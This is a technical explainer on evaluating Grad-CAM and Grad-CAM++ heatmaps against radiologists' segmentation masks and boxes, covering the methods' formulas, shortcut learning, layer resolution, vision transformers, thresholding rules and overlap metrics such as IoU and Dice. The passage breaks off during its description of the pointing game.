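# Scoring Grad-CAM and Grad-CAM++ heatmaps against expert segmentation masks in medical imaging

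## Heatmaps, expert outlines and what is in dispute

Grad-CAM and Grad-CAM++ are methods for making heatmaps from a trained image classifier. A heatmap, or saliency map, is a grid of values the size of the image, and its high values are meant to mark the places that contributed most to the classifier's output. In medical imaging, researchers often check these maps by having a radiologist outline the lesion and measuring how well the area of high values matches the outline. The value of this measurement is disputed.

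Suppose a classifier labels a chest X-ray as showing a pneumothorax, a collapsed lung in which air has leaked into the space between the lung and the chest wall. The heatmap shows a red patch over one upper corner of the chest. A radiologist who never saw the heatmap has outlined a thin rim of air in the same corner.

The classifier may have found the air, but the red patch could have other explanations. The patient may also have a chest drain, the tube that doctors insert to let the air out. If the drain runs through the same corner and the patch covers both, the picture would look the same if the classifier had responded only to the tube. The patch may also land in that corner on most X-rays, whatever they show.

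If the patch instead sits lower down, well away from the outline, there are three possible explanations. The classifier may have relied on the drain, in which case the map is correct and the classifier is at fault. The classifier may have used the rim of air, in which case the map is wrong. Or the radiologist may have missed part of the finding. The overlap is poor in all three cases, so we can't tell from the score alone which one occurred.

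In *MedicalPatchNet*, Wienholt, Kuhl and colleagues (2026) show an X-ray wrongly diagnosed with pneumothorax, on which all the heatmaps they tried highlighted the chest tube. The heatmaps could not have matched an expert's outline of a pneumothorax, since there was none, but they were still informative because they showed the reason for the mistake.

The question matters in practice because developers show a heatmap beside each prediction as a safeguard. *Can saliency maps flag chest radiograph classifier errors at a new hospital?* (Chapagai, Gurtatta and Cambria, 2026) describes the assumption behind this practice, that a reader will notice when the model relies on the wrong part of the image. Formal checks of the maps have been rare. *Explainable artificial intelligence in medical imaging* (2026), a review for radiologists, cites a survey of 490 radiology studies that used deep learning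 between 2016 and early 2021. Of these, 179 included some form of explanation, and one used a formal measure of its quality.

### What the classifier learns, and from what

Most of the classifiers in this literature are convolutional networks that learn from image-level labels. ChestX-ray14, a public collection from the US National Institutes of Health, holds 112,120 frontal chest X-rays from 30,805 patients, with labels for fourteen findings that a text-mining program took from radiologists' reports. A label records that an image shows a pneumothorax but not where it is. Qiu (2026), in *Rethinking weakly supervised localization on chest radiographs*, gives this as the reason people want a heatmap, because a reader who gets a probability without a location cannot check the model against the image.

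Training consists of showing the network an image, comparing its output with the label, and adjusting the network's weights to reduce the error. This procedure does not reward the network for using the right part of the image.

The network passes the image through a stack of layers. Each layer slides many small filters over its input, and each filter gives a high value wherever the input matches a pattern the filter learned in training. Early filters tend to respond to edges and later ones to more complicated shapes. The grid of values that one filter produces is called a feature map.

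The grids get coarser from layer to layer. The class maps Qiu uses are 7 by 7, so 49 values represent the whole chest. When a map is stretched over an X-ray 2,000 pixels wide, each cell covers a square nearly 300 pixels across, much wider than a thin rim of air. Each cell also draws on pixels well outside its square, because every layer mixes in neighbouring values. A bright cell therefore does not necessarily mean that the evidence lay beneath it.

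The network uses its last feature maps to compute one number per finding, called the class score or logit. The sigmoid function then converts the logit to a value between 0 and 1 that can serve as a probability. Logits of 0, 2 and 4 become probabilities of 0.5, about 0.88 and about 0.98. If the network has to pick exactly one class, a function called softmax instead converts the logits for all the classes together. Grad-CAM usually works from the logit because the probability hardly changes once it is close to 1, even if the evidence behind it changes a good deal.

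### Shortcuts

Because a network is trained only to predict the label, it can do well by learning a shortcut, which is a feature that predicts the label in a dataset but is not the medical finding itself. *Detecting Shortcuts in Medical Images* (2022) gives as examples pen marks in photographs of skin lesions, the patient's position in COVID-19 images, and chest drains in pneumothorax images.

The chest drain has become the standard example. In *Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging*, Oakden-Rayner, Carneiro and colleagues (2019) had a radiologist review the errors of a network trained on ChestX-ray14. Pneumothoraces without a drain were very common among the ones the network had missed. About 80% of the pneumothorax cases in the test set had a drain. A drain is a treatment, so its presence means that someone has already found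 the pneumothorax. A classifier that relies on drains will therefore do worst on untreated patients, who need it most and can die of the condition.

Newer kinds of model seem to have the same weakness. Pedersen, Sydendal and colleagues (2026), in *Look What the Probes Dragged In! Real-World Chest X-ray Shortcuts in MedCLIP*, report signs of the drain shortcut in MedCLIP, a model trained on X-rays and medical text.

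Some shortcuts have no particular location in the image. Unlike a drain, the noise or contrast typical of one manufacturer's scanner affects the whole image. Wienholt and colleagues concede that their own maps cannot isolate this kind of bias. The same limit applies to heatmaps generally, because they can only show location.

### The map and the mask

Grad-CAM and Grad-CAM++ both use gradients to weight a network's feature maps. The gradient of the logit with respect to one value in a feature map is the rate at which the logit changes as that value changes. If the gradient is 0.3, raising the value by 0.01 raises the logit by about 0.003. Software computes all these gradients in a single backward pass through the network. The two methods calculate the weights from them in slightly different ways, then add up the weighted feature maps and enlarge the result to the size of the image. Because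 a gradient describes the effect of a small change, it doesn't show how the score would change if a whole region of the X-ray were removed.

Overlays of this type go back to the early years of deep learning on chest X-rays. *CheXNet* (2017), which presented a network for detecting pneumonia, used class activation mapping, the forerunner of Grad-CAM, to combine the last layer's feature maps into one map and enlarged it to fit over the image. Class activation mapping requires a particular design in the network's final layers. Dagnaw, Zhu and colleagues (2025) explain in their survey *Explainable Artificial Intelligence in Biomedical Image Analysis* that Grad-CAM removed this restriction and so applies to many more networks.

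Grad-CAM and Grad-CAM++ heatmaps are post-hoc explanations, computed from a trained model that was not designed to produce them. Anyone with access to a suitable classifier can make one without retraining. But the classifier does not use the heatmap to make its prediction and would give the same answer if the heatmap were wrong, so the classifier's accuracy does not guarantee that the heatmap is right.

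The heatmap is compared with an expert mask, the set of pixels that a radiologist or other specialist outlined as belonging to a finding. Masks take a lot of expert time to draw and are far scarcer than labels. One widely used set comes from the SIIM-ACR pneumothorax competition. According to *Is visual explanation with Grad-CAM more reliable for deeper neural networks?* (2023), it includes manual outlines for 3,576 patients. Another is CheXlocalize, in which radiologists outlined ten kinds of finding on X-rays from Stanford's CheXpert collection.

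Many studies use a bounding box, a rectangle drawn around the finding, instead of a mask. The difference is small for a roundish nodule but can be large for a pneumothorax, because a rectangle around a curved rim of air also includes a considerable area of lung. Heatmap activation over that lung falls inside the box but outside the mask.

Both kinds of reference depend on how they were made. ChestX-ray14 has 984 boxes, and Qiu notes that a single radiologist drew each one after seeing the keyword that the text-mining program had extracted. The radiologist already knew what to look for, and no second reader drew a box for comparison, so the boxes can't show how much readers would vary.

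### Agreement, plausibility and faithfulness

Much of the confusion in this area comes from running together three properties of a map.

Localisation agreement is how well the map lines up with an expert mask. Agreement is high if the bright region falls on the outlined rim of air and on little else. *Is visual explanation with Grad-CAM more reliable for deeper neural networks?* describes roughly this ideal, with high values over the right region and a tight fit around it. Several metrics measure agreement, but all of them compare the map with the mask and don't use the classifier once the map exists.

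Plausibility is how reasonable the map looks to a human expert, regardless of which features the model used. Plausible maps often agree with the expert's mask, but they don't have to. In cardiomegaly, an enlarged heart, radiologists tend to outline the entire heart, whereas saliency maps typically highlight only the edges that best separate a large heart from a normal one. Wienholt and colleagues consider both reasonable. A radiologist might accept such a map at a glance even though it is dark over most of the mask.

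The two are easy to confuse because researchers often use one to measure the other. *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution* (2020), a paper on models of language, notes that people commonly measure plausibility by how closely a model's highlights resemble those of human annotators.

Faithfulness is how well the map reflects what the model's output depends on. *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (2020), also about language, defines it as how accurately an interpretation reflects the model's true reasoning process. That is hard to observe directly. In *Localization Gains from Explanation Regularization Should Not Be Interpreted as Faithfulness Gains*, Akter, Dalla Mura and colleagues (2026) offer a testable definition based on whether the regions that the map ranks as important affect the output under a specified intervention, such as removing them. The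 result then depends on the intervention.

A thought experiment in *MedicalPatchNet* shows how an unfaithful explanation can agree better with expert masks than a faithful one. Radiographs often carry a small "R" or "L" to mark the patient's right or left side. Suppose that every image with a fracture in a dataset has an "R", every image without one has an "L", and a network relies on the letters alone. An explanation method that highlights the letter correctly shows what the network uses, but it never hits a fracture. Another method that highlights bones at random will sometimes hit one by luck, so it scores better against expert masks. A radiologist would also find the bones a more sensible place to look.

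A map can therefore be faithful or plausible without being both. The review for radiologists describes a plausible but unfaithful map as more worrying than the reverse, because nobody can tell it from a good explanation by looking at it. *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* suggests that this combination may be the worst case where an explanation has legal consequences.

### Four views

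Some researchers consider agreement with experts a useful test of a heatmap. *Approach to Demystify Black Box AI Not Ready for Prime Time*, a Harvard Medical School news article about the study *Benchmarking saliency methods for chest X-ray interpretation* (2022), gives the basic reasoning: a heatmap could help physicians see whether a model focuses on the same areas they would or on irrelevant spots.

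Others hold that the only way to test an explanation is to change the image or the model and record what happens to the output or the map. Qiu objects that overlap does not distinguish a map that describes the prediction from one that just happens to fall on likely anatomy.

A more practical response, when a location is needed, is to train a model to find it. Arun, Gaw and colleagues (2020), in *Assessing the (Un)Trustworthiness of Saliency Maps for Localizing Abnormalities in Medical Imaging*, recommend detection models, which learn to draw boxes, or segmentation models, which learn to draw masks.

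Finally, some researchers favor building the explanation into the classifier, so that it computes its prediction from the same evidence the reader sees. Wienholt and colleagues score separate patches of the X-ray and average the scores. Prototype networks compare parts of the image with learned parts of training images.

These views overlap in practice. Wienholt and colleagues argue that scores against masks are inadequate on their own for comparing explanation methods, but they also report such scores for their own model and for Grad-CAM. Experiments can address part of the disagreement, including how much of a score comes from finding the lesion rather than guessing where lesions usually are, and whether maps that agree better with experts also tend to be more faithful. It is also unclear whether one set of masks can fairly rank a Grad-CAM map against a map from a prototype network, because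 the two may represent different things.

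## How Grad-CAM and Grad-CAM++ compute a map

Grad-CAM and Grad-CAM++ both give each feature map a single weight and differ only in how they calculate it. Using a single weight is the weakness of both methods, because a network may use the same feature differently in different parts of the image.

### Grad-CAM step by step

The first step is to choose a convolutional layer. *Grad-CAM* (Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues, 2016) recommends the last one. Later layers respond to more meaningful patterns, such as parts of objects, and the last convolutional layer still arranges its output in a spatial grid. The fully connected layers that often follow it discard spatial position.

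Write Aₖ(p) for the value of feature map k at cell p, Z for the number of cells, and S for the logit of the class. Running the image through the network gives the values Aₖ(p) and S. A backward pass then gives the gradient ∂S/∂Aₖ(p) for every cell of every feature map. Grad-CAM averages these gradients over the cells to get one weight per feature map:

wₖ = (1/Z) Σₚ ∂S/∂Aₖ(p)

It then adds up the weighted feature maps and sets negative totals to zero:

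L(p) = max(0, Σₖ wₖ Aₖ(p))

The map L has the same coarse resolution as the layer it came from. Software enlarges it to the size of the image, usually with bilinear interpolation, which blends neighbouring cells but adds no detail. The software also rescales the values to run from 0 to 1. The strongest cell therefore gets the value 1 however weak the evidence was, so a map for a finding that the classifier predicts is absent can still have a bright red spot.

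Setting negative totals to zero removes cells that count against the class. When Selvaraju and colleagues left this step out, their localisation error on ImageNet, a collection of everyday photographs, rose from about 60% to 75%. The step helps to find objects, but it hides which regions lowered the class score. For example, lung markings that reach the chest wall are evidence against a pneumothorax, but if they lower the score, they look the same on the map as background that had no effect.

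A layer with two feature maps of four cells each is enough to show what the averaging does:

| | Top left | Top right | Bottom left | Bottom right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Channel A, value | 2 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Channel A, gradient | 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Channel B, value | 0 | 0 | 3 | 0 |
| Channel B, gradient | 0 | 0 | 2 | −2 |

Grad-CAM weights each channel by its average gradient, which is 1 for channel A and 0 for channel B, whose gradients cancel out. The Grad-CAM map is therefore the same as channel A, with 2 in both top cells and 0 in both bottom cells.

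The top right cell is as bright as the top left, although its gradient is zero in both channels. A small change there would not affect the score. The bottom left cell is dark, although channel B is strongly active there and has a positive gradient. The negative gradient in the bottom right cell cancels the positive one, even though channel B is 0 in the bottom right.

### When Grad-CAM is exact

This problem cannot arise in the last layer of some networks. Class activation mapping (CAM) requires a network that ends in global average pooling and one linear layer. Pooling replaces each feature map with its mean, and the linear layer multiplies each mean by a learned weight vₖ and adds a constant b:

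S = b + Σₖ vₖ · (1/Z) Σₚ Aₖ(p)

Swapping the order of the two sums gives

S = b + (1/Z) Σₚ [ Σₖ vₖ Aₖ(p) ]

The expression in square brackets is the CAM map. The logit equals the map's average over the cells plus the constant, so the map shows how much each cell added to or subtracted from the logit.

In such a network, the gradient of S with respect to Aₖ(p) is vₖ/Z in every cell, so its average is also vₖ/Z. Grad-CAM's weights are therefore CAM's weights divided by Z, and the rescaling removes that factor. In this sense, CAM is a special case of Grad-CAM.

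*Use HiResCAM instead of Grad-CAM for faithful explanations of convolutional neural networks* (Draelos and Carin, 2020) names ResNets, DenseNets and GoogLeNet as networks of this kind. ResNets and DenseNets are common in chest X-ray research, so criticism of Grad-CAM's averaging step often doesn't apply there, as long as the map comes from the last convolutional layer.

### Grad-CAM++

Chattopadhyay, Sarkar and colleagues (2017) report two problems with Grad-CAM in *Grad-CAM++*. The map may highlight only some instances of an object that appears several times in an image, and it often covers only part of an object that appears once.

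They trace both problems to the plain average. In their illustration, three 80-cell feature maps respond to different parts of the image and have 15, 4 and 2 active cells, each with a gradient of 1. Grad-CAM's weights are then 15/80, 4/80 and 2/80, so the smallest feature nearly vanishes from the map. In an X-ray with one large and one small nodule, the small one could fade too if different feature maps respond to the two.

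Grad-CAM++ replaces the average with a weighted sum:

wₖ = Σₚ αₖ(p) · max(0, ∂S/∂Aₖ(p))

The max(0, …) discards every negative gradient, meaning every place where more of the feature would lower the score. Chattopadhyay and colleagues want the weights to reflect features that raise the output, not ones that suppress it. For the coefficients α they derive a formula with squares and cubes of the gradient. Lerma and Lucas (2022), in *Grad-CAM++ is Equivalent to Grad-CAM With Positive Gradients*, simplify it to

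αₖ(p) = 1 / (2 + Tₖ · ∂S/∂Aₖ(p))

where Tₖ is the sum of feature map k over all its cells. (Where the gradient is zero, α is zero too.) In the illustration with three feature maps, the weights become 15/17, 4/6 and 2/4. The largest is now less than twice the smallest, where before it was seven and a half times as large.

In the 2×2 example, channel A has a total of 4 and one positive gradient of 4, so α is 1/18 and the weight is 4/18, or about 0.22. Channel B has a total of 3 and a positive gradient of 2, so α is 1/8 and the weight is 0.25. Up to a common factor, the map is 0.44 in both top cells, 0.75 at the bottom left and 0 at the bottom right. The peak is now at the bottom left, which was dark in the Grad-CAM map. The two top cells are still equally bright because Grad-CAM++ also uses one weight per channel.

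Lerma and Lucas found that the α coefficients hardly matter in practice. They examined the last convolutional layer of VGG16, an older network that ends in several fully connected layers. For a sample image, the product of Tₖ and the gradient mostly lay between −0.2 and 0.15, which is small compared with the 2 in the denominator. The coefficients therefore stayed between about 0.48 and 0.53. They also clustered around one half across 10,000 photographs.

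If α is one half everywhere, Grad-CAM++ is Grad-CAM with the negative gradients removed. The three weights in the illustration then return to the proportions 15 to 4 to 2, and the correction that motivated the method is lost. The 2×2 example behaves differently only because its products, 16 and 6, are unrealistically large. In that example, removing the negative gradients and leaving out α gives 2 in both top cells and 1.5 at the bottom left, so the missing cell reappears but the peak stays in the top row.

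To compare the methods, Lerma and Lucas multiplied 4,219 photographs by their heatmaps, which darkens areas with low heatmap values, and recorded the network's probability for the correct class. This probability was on average 24% higher, in relative terms, with Grad-CAM++ than with Grad-CAM. It was only 6% higher with Grad-CAM++ than with Grad-CAM using positive gradients, and that difference shrank to 1% when they computed the gradients from the softmax output instead of the logit.

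They also found faults in the derivation. It solves for many coefficients from one equation per class, which has infinitely many solutions. It also takes the score to be the exponential of the logit, exp(S), although exp(λS) would be equally valid for any positive λ and would give different coefficients. In the 2×2 example, any λ below 1/12 puts the peak back in the top row. The denominator can also be close to zero, and in their tests a few coefficients exceeded half a million in absolute value.

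Some software that calls its method "Grad-CAM" already discards negative gradients, according to Lerma and Lucas. A study that compares "Grad-CAM" with Grad-CAM++ may therefore be comparing two nearly identical methods.

In a ResNet or DenseNet, all the gradients in a channel of the last layer have the same sign. Because Grad-CAM++ discards negative gradients, it drops every channel that counts against the finding. A cell can then be bright even though its total contribution to the logit was negative. This makes the map less exact than Grad-CAM's, but it may still agree better with expert masks if it covers more of a lesion.

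### HiResCAM and Eigen-CAM

Draelos and Carin's alternative, HiResCAM, skips the averaging and multiplies gradient and activation cell by cell:

L(p) = Σₖ ∂S/∂Aₖ(p) · Aₖ(p)

In the 2×2 example, HiResCAM gives 8 at the top left, 6 at the bottom left and 0 in both right-hand cells. If the network ends in one fully connected layer, with a separate weight for every cell of every feature map, each gradient is the corresponding weight and the logit is 8 + 6 plus a constant. Each HiResCAM value is then that cell's contribution to the logit. One of the two brightest cells in the Grad-CAM map contributed nothing.

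This is the basis of Draelos and Carin's faithfulness result, that HiResCAM at the last convolutional layer highlights exactly the locations that raise the class score in any convolutional network ending in a single fully connected layer. The result includes networks with global average pooling before the fully connected layer, for which CAM, Grad-CAM and HiResCAM all give the same map. Draelos and Carin therefore had to use versions of ResNet-34 and DenseNet-121 without this pooling to see any difference in their experiments. Crowd workers judged the Grad-CAM maps from these versions to be larger and smoother than the HiResCAM maps for most kinds of object.

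They also show two chest CT scans with lung abnormalities on which, for the same model, HiResCAM highlighted the lungs while Grad-CAM highlighted the body wall and the heart. A reader of the Grad-CAM maps would have wrongly concluded that the model was looking outside the lungs.

The guarantee does not extend to networks with several fully connected layers, such as VGG16. In *CAM-Based Methods Can See through Walls*, Taimeskhanov, Sicre and Garreau (2024) trained a network similar to VGG so that it could not use the lower part of the image. Most of the CAM methods they tried still gave that part positive scores. This can happen with Grad-CAM because a channel that matters in one place adds to the map wherever it is active, as in the top right cell of the 2×2 example.

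Even where the guarantee holds, it applies to cells of the last grid, and the evidence may lie outside the pixels a cell covers. HiResCAM (High-Resolution Class Activation Mapping) does not make the grid finer, despite its name.

Eigen-CAM (Muhammad and Yeasin, 2020) maps the first principal component of the last layer's activations without using gradients. This component is the combination of channels that accounts for the most activity across the grid. The map doesn't depend on the class, so an X-ray with both a pneumothorax and an enlarged heart gets the same map for both findings.

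### Layer choice and small lesions

By the last convolutional layer, a ResNet or DenseNet has reduced a 224×224 image to a 7×7 grid, and VGG16 has reduced it to 14×14. Each cell of the 7×7 grid covers 32×32 pixels of the image.

Many lesions are smaller than one cell. *Scaling Vision Models Does Not Consistently Improve Localisation-Based Explanation Quality* (Cedro and Chlebus, 2026) uses a pneumothorax collection in which the average expert mask covers 709 pixels at this image size, or 1.4% of the image. If a map lit exactly one cell and a lesion of average size lay entirely inside it, about 31% of the lit area would still be outside the lesion. For a thin rim of air, the share outside will usually be larger, because the rim crosses several cells and fills none of them.

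The same limit appears with other kinds of image. In *Intrapapillary Capillary Loop Classification in Magnification Endoscopy* (2021), images 256 pixels wide produced 8×8 maps, which were too coarse for the small capillaries that the diagnosis depends on. Selvaraju and colleagues had a similar problem with photographs, where 14×14 maps missed the thin frames of bicycles.

Resolution probably doesn't fully explain the poor scores. Cedro and Chlebus took as many of the brightest pixels as the mask contained and counted how many fell inside it. For Grad-CAM, the share was 0.9% to 2.4% across eleven networks, close to the 1.4% expected from random pixels. They suggest that the small masks may be one reason. But Integrated Gradients, which scores each pixel directly without a coarse grid, reached only 1.8% to 3.2%. The networks may have relied on something other than the outlined air, a possibility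 Cedro and Chlebus also consider.

Computing Grad-CAM at an earlier layer gives a finer grid, but Selvaraju and colleagues found that localisation got steadily worse as they moved to earlier layers, because early filters respond to local detail that is a weak indicator of the class. The gradients at an earlier layer also vary from cell to cell, even in a ResNet, so the averaging problem returns.

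Results from medical images are mixed. *Explainable AI Methods for Neuroimaging* (2025) tested Grad-CAM at four depths on networks that predicted properties of known brain regions from MRI scans. No depth located the regions reliably across all eight tasks. For the pallidum, a small structure deep in the brain, the true positive rate rose from 0.01 at the shallowest layer to 0.20 and 0.90 at the next two, then fell to 0.71 at the deepest. SmoothGrad, which averages pixel-level gradients over noisy copies of the image, reached 0.99.

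*MalariAI* (2026) reports a similar search across layers, using Grad-CAM++ on small crops of blood cells. Only one of the layers tested produced maps with clearly more of their total value on the annotated cells than expected by chance. That layer had a 4×4 grid, but a layer of the same size one block earlier did worse, so depth mattered as well as resolution. *MalariAI* then uses the best layer to argue that the maps concentrate on the cells. That argument is weaker if the same images were used to choose the layer and to score it, because the best of several layers will tend to score well partly by luck.

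The other option is to build a network with a finer final grid. In *Weakly-supervised localization of diabetic retinopathy lesions in retinal fundus images* (2017), the researchers stopped two early layers from skipping pixels, which gave 32×32 maps but slowed training considerably. The endoscopy researchers had their network make a prediction at several resolutions, each with its own map. *High resolution weakly supervised localization architectures for medical images* (2020) favors larger feature maps but warns that simply applying CAM to a segmentation network works less well than one might expect. All these remedies change the classifier, so they can't produce a finer map for a model a hospital already uses.

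### Vision transformers

A vision transformer cuts the image into square patches and turns each one into a list of numbers called a token, instead of computing convolutional feature maps. With patches 16 pixels wide, a 224×224-pixel image gives a 14×14 grid of 196 tokens. In each block of the network, a step called attention updates every token with information from the others. The standard design adds a class token that belongs to no patch, and the final classifier uses only this token.

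To apply Grad-CAM, researchers usually treat each position in the tokens' lists as a channel. They exclude the class token, average the gradients over the patch tokens, compute the weighted sum for each patch and arrange the results in a grid. *Weakly Supervised Pneumonia Localization from Chest X-Rays Using Deep Neural Network* (2025) describes this procedure for the last linear layer of the final block. Cedro and Chlebus instead use a normalisation layer in the final block.

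After the last attention step, the patch tokens can no longer affect the class token, so their gradients are zero, and so are any weights averaged from them. Wall, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Grad-CAM for Vision Transformers*, got nearly blank maps from the final layer of a standard model for this reason. The pneumonia procedure can therefore work only if the classifier also reads the patch tokens.

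Taking the weights from the class token's gradients is one way around the problem, and using an earlier layer is another. Wall and colleagues found that intermediate layers often gave more plausible maps, but other choices gave maps that highlighted the background or looked almost like a negative of the object. They count well over 100 reasonable ways to compute a map from one standard transformer for the same image and class, so a researcher could pick the most convincing map without readers knowing.

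Few papers give enough detail to rule this out. Of the 175 computer vision papers Wall and colleagues audited, 101 cited only methods designed for convolutional networks. Just 26 justified their adaptation or cited earlier work they had followed.

The choice is simpler for transformers that average their patch tokens and pass the result to one linear layer. *Rethinking Global Average Pooling* (2026) points out that CAM applies directly to these models, with tokens in place of grid cells. The map again accounts exactly for the logit, but each token already contains information from the whole image, so a bright patch may reflect evidence from elsewhere in the image.

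## How a map is scored against an expert mask

Researchers bring each map and its mask to the same size, normalise the map, keep the pixels above a threshold, compare those pixels with the mask, and average the results over all images into one score. Some draw a box around the kept pixels before comparing. Almost every step has several common versions, so two papers that report the same score for Grad-CAM may not have measured the same thing.

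An invented map makes the options easier to compare. The image has 1,000 pixels, the expert mask has 100, and the map takes only four values:

| Map value | Pixels in the image | Of these, inside the mask |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 20 | 20 |
| 0.6 | 120 | 60 |
| 0.4 | 140 | 10 |
| 0 | 720 | 10 |

### Resizing and normalising

Software usually enlarges the map to fit the image, but researchers may resize the mask too. In *Explainable Diabetic Retinopathy Classification Using Vision Foundation Models*, Verma, Krishna and colleagues (2026) resized the expert masks to 224×224 pixels before scoring maps of diabetic eye disease. Shrinking a mask can distort or erase a lesion only a few pixels wide.

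The usual way to rescale a map to run from 0 to 1 is to subtract its minimum and divide by its range. Verma and colleagues instead divided by the 99th percentile and capped values at 1, so a few extreme pixels no longer set the scale for the rest. But this leaves about 500 pixels of a 224×224 map tied at 1, so a score that depends on the single brightest pixel should use the uncapped map.

Each heatmap is scaled relative to its own image, so a threshold of 0.5 keeps some pixels even if the classifier detected almost nothing.

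### Choosing the threshold

The simplest rule keeps pixels above a fixed fraction of the map's range. *Higher Chest X-ray Resolution Improves Classification Performance* (2023), Qiu, and Verma and colleagues all use one half, while Selvaraju and colleagues used 15% of the maximum. On the example map, the one-half threshold keeps 140 pixels, 80 of them inside the mask, while the 15% threshold keeps 280, with 90 inside.

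*ChestX-ray8* (2017), which introduced an earlier version of ChestX-ray14 with eight findings, scaled its maps from 0 to 255 and applied thresholds of 60 and 180 separately. In the example, the lower threshold, about 0.24 of the range, would keep 280 pixels, and the higher one, about 0.71, would keep 20. *CLARiTy* (2025), which presents a transformer for locating chest findings, argues that such thresholds are not calibrated to the model or the data.

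Otsu's method picks a threshold for each map from its own values. It splits the pixels into a dark and a bright group so that the variance between the groups is as large as possible. If the groups hold fractions w₁ and w₂ of the pixels and have means μ₁ and μ₂, this variance is

w₁ · w₂ · (μ₁ − μ₂)²

For the example map, the between-class variance is 0.056 with a cut between 0 and 0.4, 0.042 with a cut between 0.4 and 0.6, and 0.015 with a cut above 0.6. Otsu's method chooses the cut with the highest variance, without using the expert mask, and so keeps 280 pixels.

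Another rule keeps the brightest 20% of pixels, which is 200 in the example. The region then has the same area for every map, which suits an enlarged heart much better than a small nodule. In the pneumothorax collection that Cedro and Chlebus used, the average mask covers 1.4% of the image, so the region would be about 14 times as large.

The remaining option is to tune the threshold on annotated images. *Top-down Neural Attention by Excitation Backprop* (2016) set the threshold to a multiple of the map's mean and chose the best multiple for each explanation method on held-out photographs. The chosen multiples ranged from 0 to 5, so using the same multiple for every method would have suited some better than others.

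*CLARiTy* tunes five settings: a high threshold to find the peaks of a map, a low one to find their extent, and three others for smoothing the map and sizing the box. For each finding, the researchers tried 15,390 combinations on annotated validation images and froze the best one before testing.

Tuning a threshold requires boxes or masks that aren't used in the final score. Qiu points out that all the boxes in ChestX-ray14 belong to the test split, so a threshold tuned on them would be scored on the same boxes.

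### Drawing a box

When the expert's reference is a bounding box, researchers usually turn the map into a box as well, but their rules for drawing it differ. Qiu draws a box around the largest connected region of kept pixels, as do Selvaraju and colleagues. Qiu also tried a box around the region that contains the map's peak. *ChestX-ray8* draws a box around every isolated region, and *Top-down Neural Attention by Excitation Backprop* draws the smallest box that holds all the kept pixels.

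If a map has one compact bright area, all these rules give the same box. If the map has a bright patch in each lung, the largest-region rule gives a box over one lung, while the box around all the bright pixels stretches across the chest and includes the heart.

A bounding box around a rim of air also includes lung, which can change a score a great deal. An L-shaped rim 40 pixels long on each side and 5 pixels thick covers 375 pixels, while its bounding box covers 1,600. A map that lit up the whole box would match it perfectly, but less than a quarter of the map's area would overlap the rim.

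### Scores that need a threshold

Write R for the region the threshold keeps, M for the mask, and |R| for the number of pixels in R. R ∩ M is the set of pixels in both, and R ∪ M is the set of pixels in at least one. The common overlap scores are:

| Score | Formula | 280 pixels kept | 140 pixels kept | 20 pixels kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IoU | \|R ∩ M\| / \|R ∪ M\| | 0.31 | 0.50 | 0.20 |
| Dice | 2\|R ∩ M\| / (\|R\| + \|M\|) | 0.47 | 0.67 | 0.33 |
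| Intersection over the predicted region (precision) | \|R ∩ M\| / \|R\| | 0.32 | 0.57 | 1.00 |
| Share of the mask covered (recall) | \|R ∩ M\| / \|M\| | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.20 |

The same map can get a different IoU depending on how many pixels are kept. With 280 pixels kept and 90 of them inside the 100-pixel mask, the union has 280 + 100 − 90 = 290 pixels, so the IoU is 90/290, or 0.31. With 140 kept and 80 inside, the IoU is 80/160, or 0.50.

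IoU (intersection over union) counts each missed lesion pixel and each stray pixel outside the lesion equally. How far a pixel's value exceeds the threshold doesn't affect the score, so a region barely above the threshold counts as much as the peak. Distance doesn't affect it either, so a map that misses a nodule by a few pixels scores 0, the same as one that highlights the wrong lung.

Dice contains the same information as IoU, because Dice = 2·IoU/(1 + IoU). The two always rank single maps in the same order, but their averages over several images can rank methods differently. Suppose one method has IoUs of 0.5 and 0.5 on two images and another has 1.0 and 0.04. The second method has the higher mean IoU, 0.52 against 0.50, but the lower mean Dice, 0.54 against 0.67.

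Dice is higher than IoU whenever the overlap is partial. Verma and colleagues report a mean Dice of 0.126 and a mean IoU of 0.068 for the same Grad-CAM maps. Comparing a Dice score from one paper with an IoU from another would be misleading.

Intersection over the predicted region ignores how much of the lesion the map missed. *A Flexible Three-Dimensional Hetero-phase Computed Tomography Hepatocellular Carcinoma (HCC) Detection Algorithm* (2021) gives a reasonable clinical reason to use it. A box that covers only part of a very large liver tumour can still direct a doctor to the tumour, and IoU would penalise that box unnecessarily. The researchers required intersection over the predicted region to be at least 0.3 and the centre of the predicted box to lie inside the expert's box.

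*ChestX-ray8* allowed a box to count as correct on intersection over the predicted box, as an alternative to IoU, because its coarse maps often produced boxes larger than the expert's. This reason is less convincing. If an oversized box contains the entire finding, the union is the predicted box, so the two scores are equal. The alternative raises scores most for boxes that are too small. In the last column of the table, a region that misses 80% of the mask scores a perfect 1.00.

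Recall has the opposite weakness, because a map that covers the entire image gets a recall of 1. *Visual Explanations from Deep Networks via Riemann-Stieltjes Integrated Gradient-based Localization* (2022) defines recall alongside IoU and precision, and recall is more useful with them than alone.

### The ceiling on IoU

An oversized region has a maximum possible IoU. Let R be ρ times the size of M, with ρ above 1. The overlap cannot be larger than the mask, and the union cannot be smaller than the region, so

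IoU = |R ∩ M| / |R ∪ M| ≤ |M| / |R| = 1/ρ

The region reaches this ceiling only if it contains the entire mask. In the example, the 280-pixel region has ρ = 2.8 and a ceiling of 0.36, and its IoU of 0.31 is close to that ceiling. The 140-pixel region has a higher IoU, 0.50, but is further below its ceiling of 0.71. A low IoU can therefore mean that the map is in the wrong place or just that the region is too big.

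Qiu applies this bound to boxes from a DenseNet-121 on ChestX-ray14. The median Grad-CAM box was 2.8 times the size of the expert's box, so at least half of the Grad-CAM boxes could not have reached an IoU of 0.5 wherever they were placed. The median CAM box was 5.92 times the size of the expert's box, which limits its IoU to 0.17.

Perhaps for this reason, chest X-ray studies often set a low threshold for overlap. They count a finding as located if the overlap reaches the threshold, then report the share of findings located. *Higher Chest X-ray Resolution Improves Classification Performance* requires an IoU of only 0.1, which a box nearly ten times the area of the finding can reach. At that threshold, the 280-pixel and 140-pixel regions both count as successes, so the reported share doesn't reflect the difference between 0.31 and 0.50.

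### Scores that need no threshold

The pointing game uses only the brightest point of the map. If that point lies inside the mask, the map scores a hit, and the result is

hit rate = hits / (hits + misses)

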